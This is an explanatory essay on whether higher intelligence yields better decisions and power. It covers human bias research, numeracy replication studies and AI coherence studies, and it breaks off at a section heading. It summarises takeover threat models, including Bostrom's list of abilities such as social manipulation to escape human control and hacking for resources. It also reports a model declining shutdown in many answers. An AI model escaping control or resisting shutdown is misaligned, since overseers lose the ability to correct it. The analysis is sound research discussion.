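# Whether greater intelligence brings better decisions and general superiority

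## The claim, and two meanings of "intelligence"

Much of the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assumes that a more intelligent agent (a person, animal or machine that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) will decide better, succeed more often, and end up in control of less intelligent agents. The usual evidence is the human species. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) credited humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. His 2014 book of the same name extended the reasoning to machines and defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. If better brains made humans dominant over other animals, a machine with far greater ability might come to dominate humans.

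Critics reply that there are limits to what thinking can achieve. Some systems are too chaotic to predict and some problems too hard to compute. Experiments take time, and people can withhold money or trust from even a very clever agent.

### From cognitive ability to control

The assumption is that cognitive ability leads to accurate prediction, then to good decisions, good results, and finally control over others. Cognitive ability here means skill at learning, reasoning and processing information, which intelligence tests and AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are designed to measure. A quick mind may help a merchant read the weather records and forecast when the storm season will begin, but the forecast is useless unless she uses it to choose a sailing date. Even if she chooses sensibly, a freak storm could still sink the ship, and delivering the cargo safely would not give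 her authority over other merchants. Similarly, the ability that let Richard Trevithick invent the high-pressure steam engine did not keep him from dying poor.

Evidence for one link does not settle the whole claim, because the two ends of a chain can be weakly correlated even when every link is strong. Suppose that each of the four links has a correlation of 0.7, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and that each item affects later items only through the next one. In the simplest linear model, the correlation between the two ends is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24. These numbers are invented, and cognitive ability may also help directly at several points. For example, a clever merchant may be able to persuade people as well as read records.

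*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions: IQ testing, complex problem-solving, reward optimisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency, and predictive ability. Chen found that predictive ability explains a great deal and is practical to test, but does not explain how an agent gets from a prediction to a benefit. Chen therefore proposes adding "gainability", the ability to benefit from one's predictions. This definition is fuller, but it makes benefiting from predictions part of what "intelligence" means, so nobody can then test whether intelligence leads to that benefit.

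Luck also affects how decisions turn out. A decision is good to the extent that it serves the chooser's goals, given what the chooser could know at the time, so a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose an urn holds 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, and people can bet $100 at even odds on the colour of the next ball. Anna counts the balls and bets on red. Her average gain is 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100, or $20 a draw. Ben bets on blue because he likes the colour, and he loses an average of $20 a draw. If Anna can afford to lose $100, she has made the better decision whichever ball comes out. Yet there is a 40% chance that Ben wins and Anna loses on a single draw. If they play 101 times, returning the ball after each draw, Anna has about a 98% chance of finishing ahead of Ben.

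An observer can therefore learn little about a decision from a single result, but a good deal from the results of many similar choices. Wars, elections and new companies seldom provide enough similar cases for this. Anna also can't raise her success rate above 60 percent by thinking longer, unless she finds a way to learn which ball is coming.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Intelligence brings success" can mean several things. Taken literally, it means that more intelligence always improves results, which a single brilliant person with a ruinous plan disproves. A more careful claim is that, of two agents with the same money, information, allies and luck, the one with greater cognitive ability does better. In economic terms, the marginal return to intelligence is positive. The boldest claim is that enough intelligence outweighs every other advantage, so a sufficiently clever agent defeats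 opponents who start with far more money, weapons and allies. Warnings that a superintelligence would seize control from humanity depend on something close to this claim, because humans would begin with nearly all the resources. A weaker claim would be enough if people handed over those resources themselves.

The bold claim does not follow from the careful one. Suppose an agent's result is *x* × *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is cognitive ability and *x* is everything else. More ability always raises the result, so the careful claim holds. But *c*/(1 + *c*) never reaches 1, so an agent with *x* = 1 stays below 1 however clever it becomes, while a rival with *x* = 3 and *c* = 1 gets 1.5. Now suppose the result is *x* × *c*. The rival gets 3, and the first agent overtakes it once its ability passes 3. Both formulas are simplifications. Which is closer to the truth is an empirical question, and the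 answer probably differs between science, business and war.

Critics and defenders have often disagreed about what the claim is. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objected to three assumptions he found there: that intelligence is a one-dimensional quantity, that a large gain in intelligence entails a correspondingly large gain in power, and that great intelligence entails "virtual omnipotence". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom claims nothing so strong. The reply argues that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees although human power has plain limits, and that an AI could have the same kind of advantage over humans without being omnipotent.

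MIRI called Davis's wording of the link between intelligence and power too strong, and added in brackets that the link would be trivial if "intelligence" already meant a specific kind of power. That remark deserves more attention than it got, because many writers on the subject do use the word that way.

### The narrow sense and the broad sense

In the narrow sense, intelligence is cognitive ability. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes a statement, signed by 52 experts, that describes intelligence as a very general mental capability, including reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thinking and learning from experience. In the broad sense, intelligence is goal-achieving ability, meaning the capacity to reach one's goals in many settings by whatever means. After surveying psychologists' definitions, Legg and Hutter chose the broad sense and defined intelligence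 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and leave open which capacities produce it.

They also gave the broad sense a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and μ is an environment, meaning any task or world that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the sum runs over all such environments. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) informally describes the score as the sum of an agent's performance across all environments, with simpler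 ones counting for more.

Outside mathematics, the broad sense has the awkward consequence of making the most powerful people the most intelligent. In May 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel described giving the broad definition to someone who had asked him what intelligence is. The questioner replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded the point. He had in effect defined intelligence as power, and by that standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter similarly note that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

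Under the broad definition, "the smarter are more powerful" is true because of what its words mean, like "bachelors are unmarried." No fact about dictators or physicists could count against it, so it predicts nothing. Under the narrow definition, it is an empirical claim that might be false. Patel suspects that skill with abstract concepts correlates only weakly with extreme power, perhaps even less than height does, though he gave no data for that comparison. He attributes power mainly to authority and trust.

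One reader replied to Patel by asking whether ten more IQ points would make Trump more effective at reaching his goals, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. These are fair questions, and they show a limit of the Stalin example. The most powerful people are not the highest scorers on tests, which counts against the view that intelligence always wins. But they also differ from everyone else in charisma, ambition, appetite for risk and luck, so we can learn little from their test scores about the effect of intelligence when other things are equal.

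The mathematical version avoids part of the objection. In Legg and Hutter's formula, every agent faces the same set of environments, and an army or a party machine would be part of the environment, so Stalin would get no credit for commanding one. But because the formula defines a higher score as a higher average reward under identical conditions, the other-things-equal claim is true by definition, at least on average across environments. We can't learn from the formula whether an agent that excels at mathematics would also get a high score.

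### How arguments slide between the senses

The writer Magnus Vinding explains the whole dispute by this ambiguity. He uses "Intelligence 1" for individual cognitive abilities and "Intelligence 2" for the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Everyone can agree that cognitive abilities are part of the ability to achieve goals, but people disagree about how large a part. Sending a spaceship to the moon, for example, takes cognitive ability, but also factories, fuel, instruments and many thousands of people.

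Vinding then describes two simple models of economic and technological growth. In Model 1, individual cognitive ability is by far the main driver of progress and the main bottleneck. Once machines surpass people in enough cognitive skills, the bottleneck disappears, and the economy might double in months or weeks. In Model 2, cognitive ability is one bottleneck among many. Tools help make the next generation of tools, and limits in hardware, energy and manufacturing hold back the whole system even when one part improves greatly. Under Model 2, growth would continue roughly along existing trends. Vinding places Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, near Model 1, and the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher François Chollet near Model 2.

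He favours Model 2, partly on historical grounds. Human brains have not grown over the last 20,000 years, and some groups before then may have had brains 15 to 20 percent larger than today's average. Nearly all economic growth has come since then, as tools and culture accumulated. He adds that computers have surpassed people at more and more tasks since about 1950, while world economic growth fell from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to around 3 percent in the 2010s.

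Vinding's point about brains is the stronger of his arguments, but it shows only that tools and culture can transform a society whose brains stay the same, not what a large rise in cognitive ability would do. The growth figures are weaker evidence, as he admits. One reader pointed out that slower population growth explains much of the decline, though growth per person in rich countries has fallen too. The figures also end in the early 2020s, and for most of the period computers excelled only at narrow tasks such as arithmetic. A defender of Model 1 can therefore argue that computers did not yet have the decisive skills.

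The two models help show where a writer changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through an argument. A writer might observe that AI systems do better every year on tests of reasoning, and conclude that they will soon be more intelligent than people in the narrow sense. The writer then switches to the broad sense, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, and concludes that such systems will achieve theirs even against human opposition. But the writer has not argued that better test performance leads to success against opposition, which is the whole question. To someone who believes Model 1, that step hardly seems to need an argument. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake, by arguing that because physicists do not run the world, a machine far better than any physicist would gain no advantage.

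In the discussion of Vinding's essay, a critic made this complaint about Yudkowsky's own usage. Yudkowsky has defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is the broad sense. Yet he also warns of a superintelligent program that starts with very little ability to influence the world. If superintelligence means a vast ability to achieve goals, such a program is close to a contradiction. The same critic offered a charitable reading, that Yudkowsky measures intelligence in the broad sense and is confident that high cognitive ability is enough to produce it. That is an empirical belief, and it needs evidence.

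### What a superintelligence would be better at

"More intelligent" could also mean several things within the narrow sense. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which Katja Grace summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. Grace compares these improvements to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

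The three forms suit different tasks. In Grace's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. Bostrom calls this a difference in "direct reach", but he thinks the three forms have the same "indirect reach", since each could eventually create the others.

Davis argues that a machine that runs ten times as fast only saves time, because the slower machine can do everything the faster one can if its owner waits. MIRI answers that saving time is the worry. At a millionfold speed-up, which Bostrom considers physically possible, a community of AI scientists would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. The arithmetic is correct, but these figures measure thinking, not results. MIRI grants that if a discovery first requires a massive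 particle accelerator, the resources to build one may matter more than the speed of thought.

For practical purposes, Bostrom cares more about particular abilities than about a general score. If we learned that some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he says, we would have no idea what it could do. It might just have a bundle of tricks for solving test questions. He instead lists six "cognitive superpowers", which Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 8*. Intelligence amplification lets an AI improve itself. Strategizing helps it achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Social manipulation helps it win support and escape human control, and hacking helps it get hardware, money and infrastructure. It can use technology research to develop weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity to make money.

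Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. This definition assumes a good deal of success, since an AI that can out-strategize everyone else on Earth combined is already close to winning, whatever its test scores. The list is therefore a good account of what an AI would need in order to take control, but it is not evidence that rising cognitive ability will produce those abilities.

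Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares accept much of this. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No". They agree that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but they deny that the bottlenecks must lie close to the human level. They point out that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans still far outstrip chimpanzees.

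Davis had already challenged the comparison with chimpanzees. He wrote that much larger increases in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no such gain in power, and that a supercomputer might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse. MIRI replied that a millionfold advantage in speed is a far bigger gap than any between elephants and mice. That reply is reasonable about speed, but the chimpanzee comparison has another weakness. The humans who outstrip chimpanzees have language, tools and the accumulated knowledge of thousands of generations, and a single person without any of these would have a much smaller lead. The comparison supports the view that a difference in brains can matter enormously over time, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the individual mind and how much from what people have accumulated and shared.

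## Cognitive ability and sound judgement in people

Psychologists have tested the link between cognitive ability and good decisions by comparing people with one another. They usually set problems in which logic, probability or consistency determines the right answer, and count the errors, rather than grade decisions by their results, which depend partly on luck. Suppose a patient accepts an operation when the surgeon says that 90 percent of patients survive, but would have refused it if the surgeon had said that 10 percent die. The two statements describe the same risk, so the patient's choice depends on the wording. Psychologists call a systematic error like this a bias, and this particular one a framing effect.

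In an interview with Hale (2010), the research group of the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak described the correlations between intelligence and tests of rational thinking as "surprisingly low". They were surprising because scores on nearly all tests of cognitive ability correlate with one another. For example, someone with a large vocabulary also tends to be good at puzzles about shapes.

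### Capacity and disposition

Stanovich explains this by distinguishing the ability to reason from the disposition to use it. In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the right answer is five cents. Most adults can do this arithmetic, but the people who get it wrong usually stop at the first answer that comes to mind. Psychologists call them "cognitive misers" because they use as little mental effort as they can.

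The explanation draws on dual-process theories, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) trace to work in the 1970s and 1980s. These theories distinguish fast, automatic thinking ("System 1") from slow, deliberate reasoning ("System 2"). On Stanovich's account, deliberate reasoning corrects a wrong intuition only if the person notices that the first answer may be wrong, knows a rule that gives a better one, such as a rule of probability, and has enough mental capacity to hold back the first answer while working out another.

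Intelligence tests measure problem-solving ability well. But people taking a test know that each question is a problem to solve, so their scores are little guide to whether they would notice a problem without a prompt. A clever investor might keep a falling share for years because of what she paid for it, without ever asking whether she would buy it today. She could easily answer that question, but her intelligence doesn't help her because she never asks it. Stanovich's account therefore predicts that some very able people will judge badly because they don't stop to think or never learned the relevant rule.

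The bat-and-ball problem comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich found that scores helped predict who would make other reasoning errors, even after they statistically controlled for intelligence and other individual differences. They suggest that the test picks up the tendency to save effort, which intelligence tests do not assess. This is imperfect support for the distinction between cognitive ability and sound judgement, because the questions also require some arithmetic, so a high score reflects some mathematical skill as well as a habit of checking.

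### Which errors cleverer people avoid

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reported seven studies in which many biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. These included framing effects and anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls a person's later estimate towards it. They also included the sunk-cost effect, in which people continue with a bad project because of money already spent, and outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out.

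In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that more able people did avoid certain other errors. One was denominator neglect, such as preferring to draw from a bowl with 9 winning tickets in 100 rather than one with 1 in 10, because nine sounds like more. Another was belief bias, accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion seems true. More able people were also less likely to mistakenly pick just the obvious cards in the four-card selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

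They also avoided probability matching, which means predicting each outcome as often as it occurs. With the urn of 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, someone who matches predicts red on 60 percent of draws and blue on the other 40 percent, and will be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent of the time. Someone who always predicts red will be right 60 percent of the time. A person who stops to do this calculation will see that matching is a mistake.

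The two lists of errors differ partly because of how researchers run the experiments. A participant facing the four-card task can see that it is a puzzle. In a typical framing experiment, each participant reads only one version of the question. One group reads that 90 percent survive, and another reads that 10 percent die. The bias appears only when researchers compare the groups, so even a brilliant participant has no visible mistake to notice. *What intelligence tests miss*, a British Psychological Society article by Stanovich's group, reports that when each participant sees only one version, many of the classic biases are quite independent of intelligence.

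This finding applies only when each person sees one version of the problem. More intelligent people may well be more consistent when they see both. But a patient usually hears the risk described once, in the surgeon's choice of words, so the one-version experiment is closer to everyday life, where greater intelligence gives the patient little protection.

Myside bias, the tendency to search for and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, is more worrying. Stanovich (2013) reported that its size is very weakly related to intelligence across many kinds of experiment. In one task, people gave more arguments for their own position than against it, and more intelligent participants were as one-sided as the rest. The participants could have noticed the problem, because they all knew that the other side had arguments.

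Many of these results come from university students, which may make ability look less important than it is. Students differ less in cognitive ability than the general population, and a narrow range weakens correlations. If ability and good judgement had a correlation of 0.5 among all adults, and students' abilities varied only 60 percent as widely, the correlation among students would be about 0.33 in a simple linear model. The narrow range could therefore hide a modest correlation, but it would not eliminate a strong one.

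Cleverer people are also no better at seeing their own biases. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) studied the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to think that others are more biased than they are themselves. People who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability and reflective thinking had slightly larger blind spots, if anything. People who thought themselves unusually immune to a bias such as anchoring were generally no less prone to it when tested, so the larger blind spots do not seem to come from cleverer people correctly judging that they are less biased.

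The journalist Jonah Lehrer reported this study in the *New Yorker* under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A post on the forum LessWrong, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, objected that Lehrer had misread the study. The study found that cleverness does not shrink the blind spot, but it did not find that clever people are more biased in general. The researchers wrote that in most earlier work, people with higher cognitive ability had shown less bias or about the same amount.

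### Skin cream and gun control

If cleverness gives little protection against myside bias, it might even make the bias worse, because a clever person can find better reasons for what she already wants to believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this with 1,111 adults in the United States. They first measured each person's numeracy, meaning skill at reasoning with numbers and the habit of using it, with a set of word problems. They then asked everyone to interpret the results of an invented study. Some participants read about a new skin cream, and saw a table like this one:

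| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 |

People who used the cream did worse than people who did not. *When Numbers Get Politicized*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, calculates that 223 of 298 users improved, or 75 percent, compared with 107 of 128 non-users, or 84 percent. Comparing rates is the right method because the raw counts can make the cream seem effective. Among users, 223 got better and only 75 got worse, but this ignores the people who went without the cream. Comparing the 223 users who improved with the 107 non-users who improved is also misleading, because far more people used the cream.

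Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The rows showed cities with and without a ban, and the columns showed cities where crime had increased or decreased. With "crime increased" above the first column, the data favour the ban, because crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with a ban and 84 percent of those without. The tempting but wrong answer is that the ban made crime worse. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants in each topic, so the correct answer did not always favour the cream or the ban.

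Overall, 59 percent of participants answered wrongly, which is worse than guessing. Numeracy helped on the skin cream problem, though mostly near the top of the scale. Fewer than half of the people with above-average scores got it right, compared with 75 percent of those in the top tenth. On the gun ban problem, even the top tenth were right only 57 percent of the time.

Kahan and his colleagues then used a statistical model to compare people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered three. When the correct answer suited their politics, the more numerate did better by 32 percentage points among liberal Democrats and 21 among conservative Republicans. When the correct answer went against their politics, the advantage fell to 11 points for the Democrats and 3 for the Republicans. The gap between people whose politics favoured the right answer and people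 whose politics favoured the wrong one was therefore wider among the highly numerate, at 45 points, than among the less numerate, at 25.

In the researchers' explanation, numerate readers accept the tempting answer when it is politically welcome, as other readers do. When it is unwelcome, they work out the percentages, which less numerate readers may be unable to do. This fits Stanovich's account and adds that people's motives affect when they use their capacity.

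Kahan and colleagues also deny that these biased readers are being foolish. One citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but she may lose her friends' trust if she holds an opinion they reject. If she cares more about keeping her friends than about being right, a biased reading of the evidence serves her goals even when it leads her to a false conclusion. A society of people who each reason this way can still end up with bad policies. Kahan and colleagues say that such issues are rare, and that people who understand science well generally use that understanding to make better decisions.

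The central result of this famous study is statistically shaky. The extra 20-point gap had a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could plausibly have been as small as 4. An early study by Ballarini and Sloman failed to find the effect. A post on the website of Kahan's own research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. The original researchers also argued that a fair test needed a large sample representative of Americans.

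Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, ran such a test with 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel. They publicly registered their plan in advance and checked with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. Participants saw the same numbers as in Kahan's study, but each read about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

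People showed political bias: they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped almost equally whether the answer was welcome (an estimated benefit of 0.111) or unwelcome (0.110). On gun control, more numerate people even showed less bias, with a political gap of 2 points among those above the median for numeracy and 19 points among those below it. That difference may be due to chance, since only about 470 people would have read about guns if the five groups were equal in size.

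Most earlier attempts had also failed to replicate Kahan's finding. Stagnaro and his colleagues cite one independent team that replicated it, in Australia, six that did not, and three with mixed results, including a preregistered study by Persson and colleagues (2021). Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 adults recruited online. They did not find Kahan's effect when they sorted people by political identity, but they did when they sorted them by their earlier opinion about gun control. Stagnaro's team had also tried sorting people by earlier opinion and found no effect. Yu and Opfer's preregistration was also less strict, because they had already analysed data from 429 participants when they recorded their plan.

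This evidence suggests that politics biases how people interpret data, and that skill with numbers neither removes the bias nor reliably makes it worse. People who are better with numbers are still right more often.

Political divides can nevertheless be wider among more intelligent people in opinion surveys. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes a study that followed 1,267 US residents from February to July 2020 and found a wider political divide over COVID-19 among those with higher cognitive ability. Such surveys do not conflict with the replications, because everyone in the table experiment reads the same numbers, while in ordinary life clever partisans may follow more political news and know better what their own side thinks. That would widen the divide between opposing sides even if they reasoned fairly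 about what they read.

### Broad tests and real-life outcomes

The weak correlations for single biases understate how much ability matters for good judgement overall. A single problem is a noisy measure, just as one question would be a poor test of someone's French. Take a hypothetical set of ten judgement tasks, each of which has a correlation of 0.25 with cognitive ability and 0.15 with each of the other tasks. The total score over all ten would have a correlation of about 0.52 with ability.

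Researchers who combine many tasks do find a substantial relation between intelligence and rationality. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, 2021) used a statistical method that estimates what several tests have in common and sets aside the noise in each. It found that the two abilities were strongly related, though far from identical. Stanovich's group had already built a broad test of rational thinking, and total scores on it also correlate substantially with intelligence. In this research, then, more intelligent people tended to be more rational. Intelligence helps most when a person can see that there is a problem and knows a rule that solves it, as with the urn or the skin cream.

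Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, examined whether performance on such tests is related to life outside the laboratory. They gave seven decision tasks to people from diverse backgrounds. In one, participants applied a stated rule to choose the best of several products. In another, they decided whether to abandon an investment whose costs they could not recover. People who did well on one task tended to do well on the others, so the researchers combined the results into a single score for decision-making competence, which correlated with cognitive ability and with social and economic status.

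The researchers then asked participants about bad outcomes that can follow from poor decisions, from small mishaps to bankruptcy. People with greater decision-making competence reported fewer of them, even when the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. Parker and Fischhoff had found in an earlier study that more competent adolescents took fewer harmful risks than others of the same cognitive ability. So decision-making competence includes something that ability tests do not measure, and it seems to help people avoid bad outcomes.

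This evidence is also limited because participants reported their own outcomes and may have forgotten or hidden some. Wealth could explain part of the relation, since a rich person can make the same bad investment as a poor one and avoid bankruptcy. Controlling for income or class only roughly removes such differences.

A later review, *Decision-making competence*, suggests that good decisions may depend on motivation, emotional control and experience as well as reasoning ability. Comparing age groups is useful because the ability to solve unfamiliar problems declines in later life while experience grows. In *Explaining adult age differences in decision-making competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2012) found that older adults did worse on some decision tasks, but not on those where experience could help.

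People can also learn to decide better without becoming cleverer. *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* mentions a teaching programme that improved decision-making competence among high-school students. A good diagram can also reduce the skill with numbers that a problem requires. When Yu and Opfer presented the figures from Kahan's problem as marks along a line instead of in a table, accuracy was 75 percent higher, whether or not the correct answer suited the participant's politics.

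### Beyond the human range

These studies compare people with other people, and a correlation within that range may be a poor guide to far greater ability. In the skin-cream problem, for example, most people with low or middling numeracy got the answer wrong, so a researcher who had tested only them might have concluded that numeracy hardly matters. The large improvement came in the top tenth, where 75 percent were right. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so the curve has to flatten above that level, and extending a straight line from any part of it would give misleading estimates for the rest.

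A correlation near zero between ability and a bias might mean that ability has no bearing on the bias, or that nobody in the study had enough ability to overcome it. A mind that routinely translated "90 percent survive" into "10 percent die" would be immune to that framing effect even if it saw only one version. People can do this too, but it takes effort and they rarely bother. If much greater ability made the effort trivial, a cognitive miser would have less reason to avoid it, and the gap between what people can do and what they tend to do might shrink.

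That argument is speculative. It is plausible for carelessness, where the person would welcome the right answer if finding it took little effort, but weaker for myside bias, where she may not want the right answer. More ability would make it easier to check an unwelcome conclusion, but also easier to explain it away, and we cannot tell from the studies of numeracy which effect would be stronger at levels far above those of any participant. All the participants were human, with broadly similar emotions and group loyalties. A different kind of mind might lack those motives, or have others that distort its judgement in ways we could not discover by studying humans.

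## Whether more capable AI systems decide better

A large language model is an AI program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text, and it keeps no memory of earlier conversations unless someone supplies the record. Researchers can therefore ask a model the same question thirty times and see whether it makes the same mistake each time, a test that psychologists cannot run on people. Researchers can also vary ability by choosing a larger model or by letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

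On most tests, larger models make fewer mistakes. Longer reasoning usually helps too, but it makes some answers worse. Models that do well on questions with checkable answers can still choose badly when they run a shop or work on an open research question.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy has a bias. A scale that gives a different reading each time has variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of AI models in the same way:

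error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. The researchers wanted to know how very capable AI systems will fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal has a large bias, while one that fails differently each time is more like a factory that has accidents. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

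error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a question has four options and A is right. One way to score an answer is to write 1 for the option the model picks and 0 for the others, do the same for the right answer, and add up the squared differences. A right answer then has an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 2. Here are two invented models that answer the question many times:

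| | Picks A (right) | Picks B (wrong) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 60% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Newer model | 90% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The older model's average answer is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.6)², or 0.72, and variance makes up the rest of its error. The newer model has one-sixth of the error but is more than twice as "incoherent". A rise in this measure therefore means that the remaining errors are less systematic, not that the model decides worse. Less systematic errors are often easier to correct. If each model answers three times and the majority answer is used, the newer one is right 97 percent of the time but the older one only 35 percent, because it gives the wrong answer more often than the right one and voting amplifies that difference.

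Hägele and his colleagues tested three models from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The tests included hard science questions, general knowledge and software repairs, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate, and improved fastest on the hardest questions. Their errors also became less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

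The researchers saw the same pattern in a simpler experiment, which trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. In effect, they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers also cite a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but a survey of impressions is weak evidence about behaviour.

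Incoherence rose more reliably with the length of reasoning than with model size. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The long runs were more incoherent, though about as accurate. This comparison can't show that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model that gets confused partway through may reason for longer as a result. When the researchers allowed more reasoning, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that long reasoning is at least partly a symptom of confusion.

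Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. With nine independent answers, the newer model in the table would have a variance of 0.02 instead of 0.18, and its error would fall from 0.20 to 0.04. An AI that acts in the world often can't do this, because actions such as payments can't be repeated and averaged. It can still compare nine drafts of an email before sending one.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results support this only for tasks like the ones they tested, which had clear right answers and, they believe, training goals that matched what people wanted. They acknowledge that with a badly specified goal, bias could become the main source of error as models improve. Total error matters more to decision quality than how much of it is bias, and total error fell as models grew.

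### Do preferences become more coherent?

A year earlier, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Utility Engineering* that AI models become more coherent as they grow. The researchers described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked each model to answer with a single letter for the one it preferred.

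Mazeika and his colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. An agent with such preferences has no best choice among the three. A model that chose by tossing a coin would form cycles 25 percent of the time, because 2 of the 8 possible patterns of preference among three outcomes are cycles. The largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time. Larger models also had more definite preferences, which changed less with how the researchers presented the choice. The researchers could therefore assign each outcome a number, its utility, that predicted the models' choices fairly well.

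These findings are compatible with those of Hägele's team. Mazeika's team combined answers from repeated runs, with the two options in both orders, before looking for cycles. Combining answers removes much of the variation that Hägele's team measured. The choices were also quick, whereas Hägele's team found the most variation in long tasks. On easy questions, Hägele's team also found that larger models were more coherent. A model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still carry out a long plan erratically.

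Mazeika and his colleagues regard the rankings as value systems that could come to guide what AI systems do, but Hägele and his colleagues doubt that AI systems will pursue any goal consistently. Settling this would require measuring a model's preferences and then checking whether it pursues them through a long task. The preferences may also change with how much the model reasons. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60 percent of its answers when it reasoned little and 47 percent when it reasoned at length.

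Coherent preferences also don't guarantee good decisions. Ben, who bet on blue at every draw from the urn, was consistent and still lost money.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

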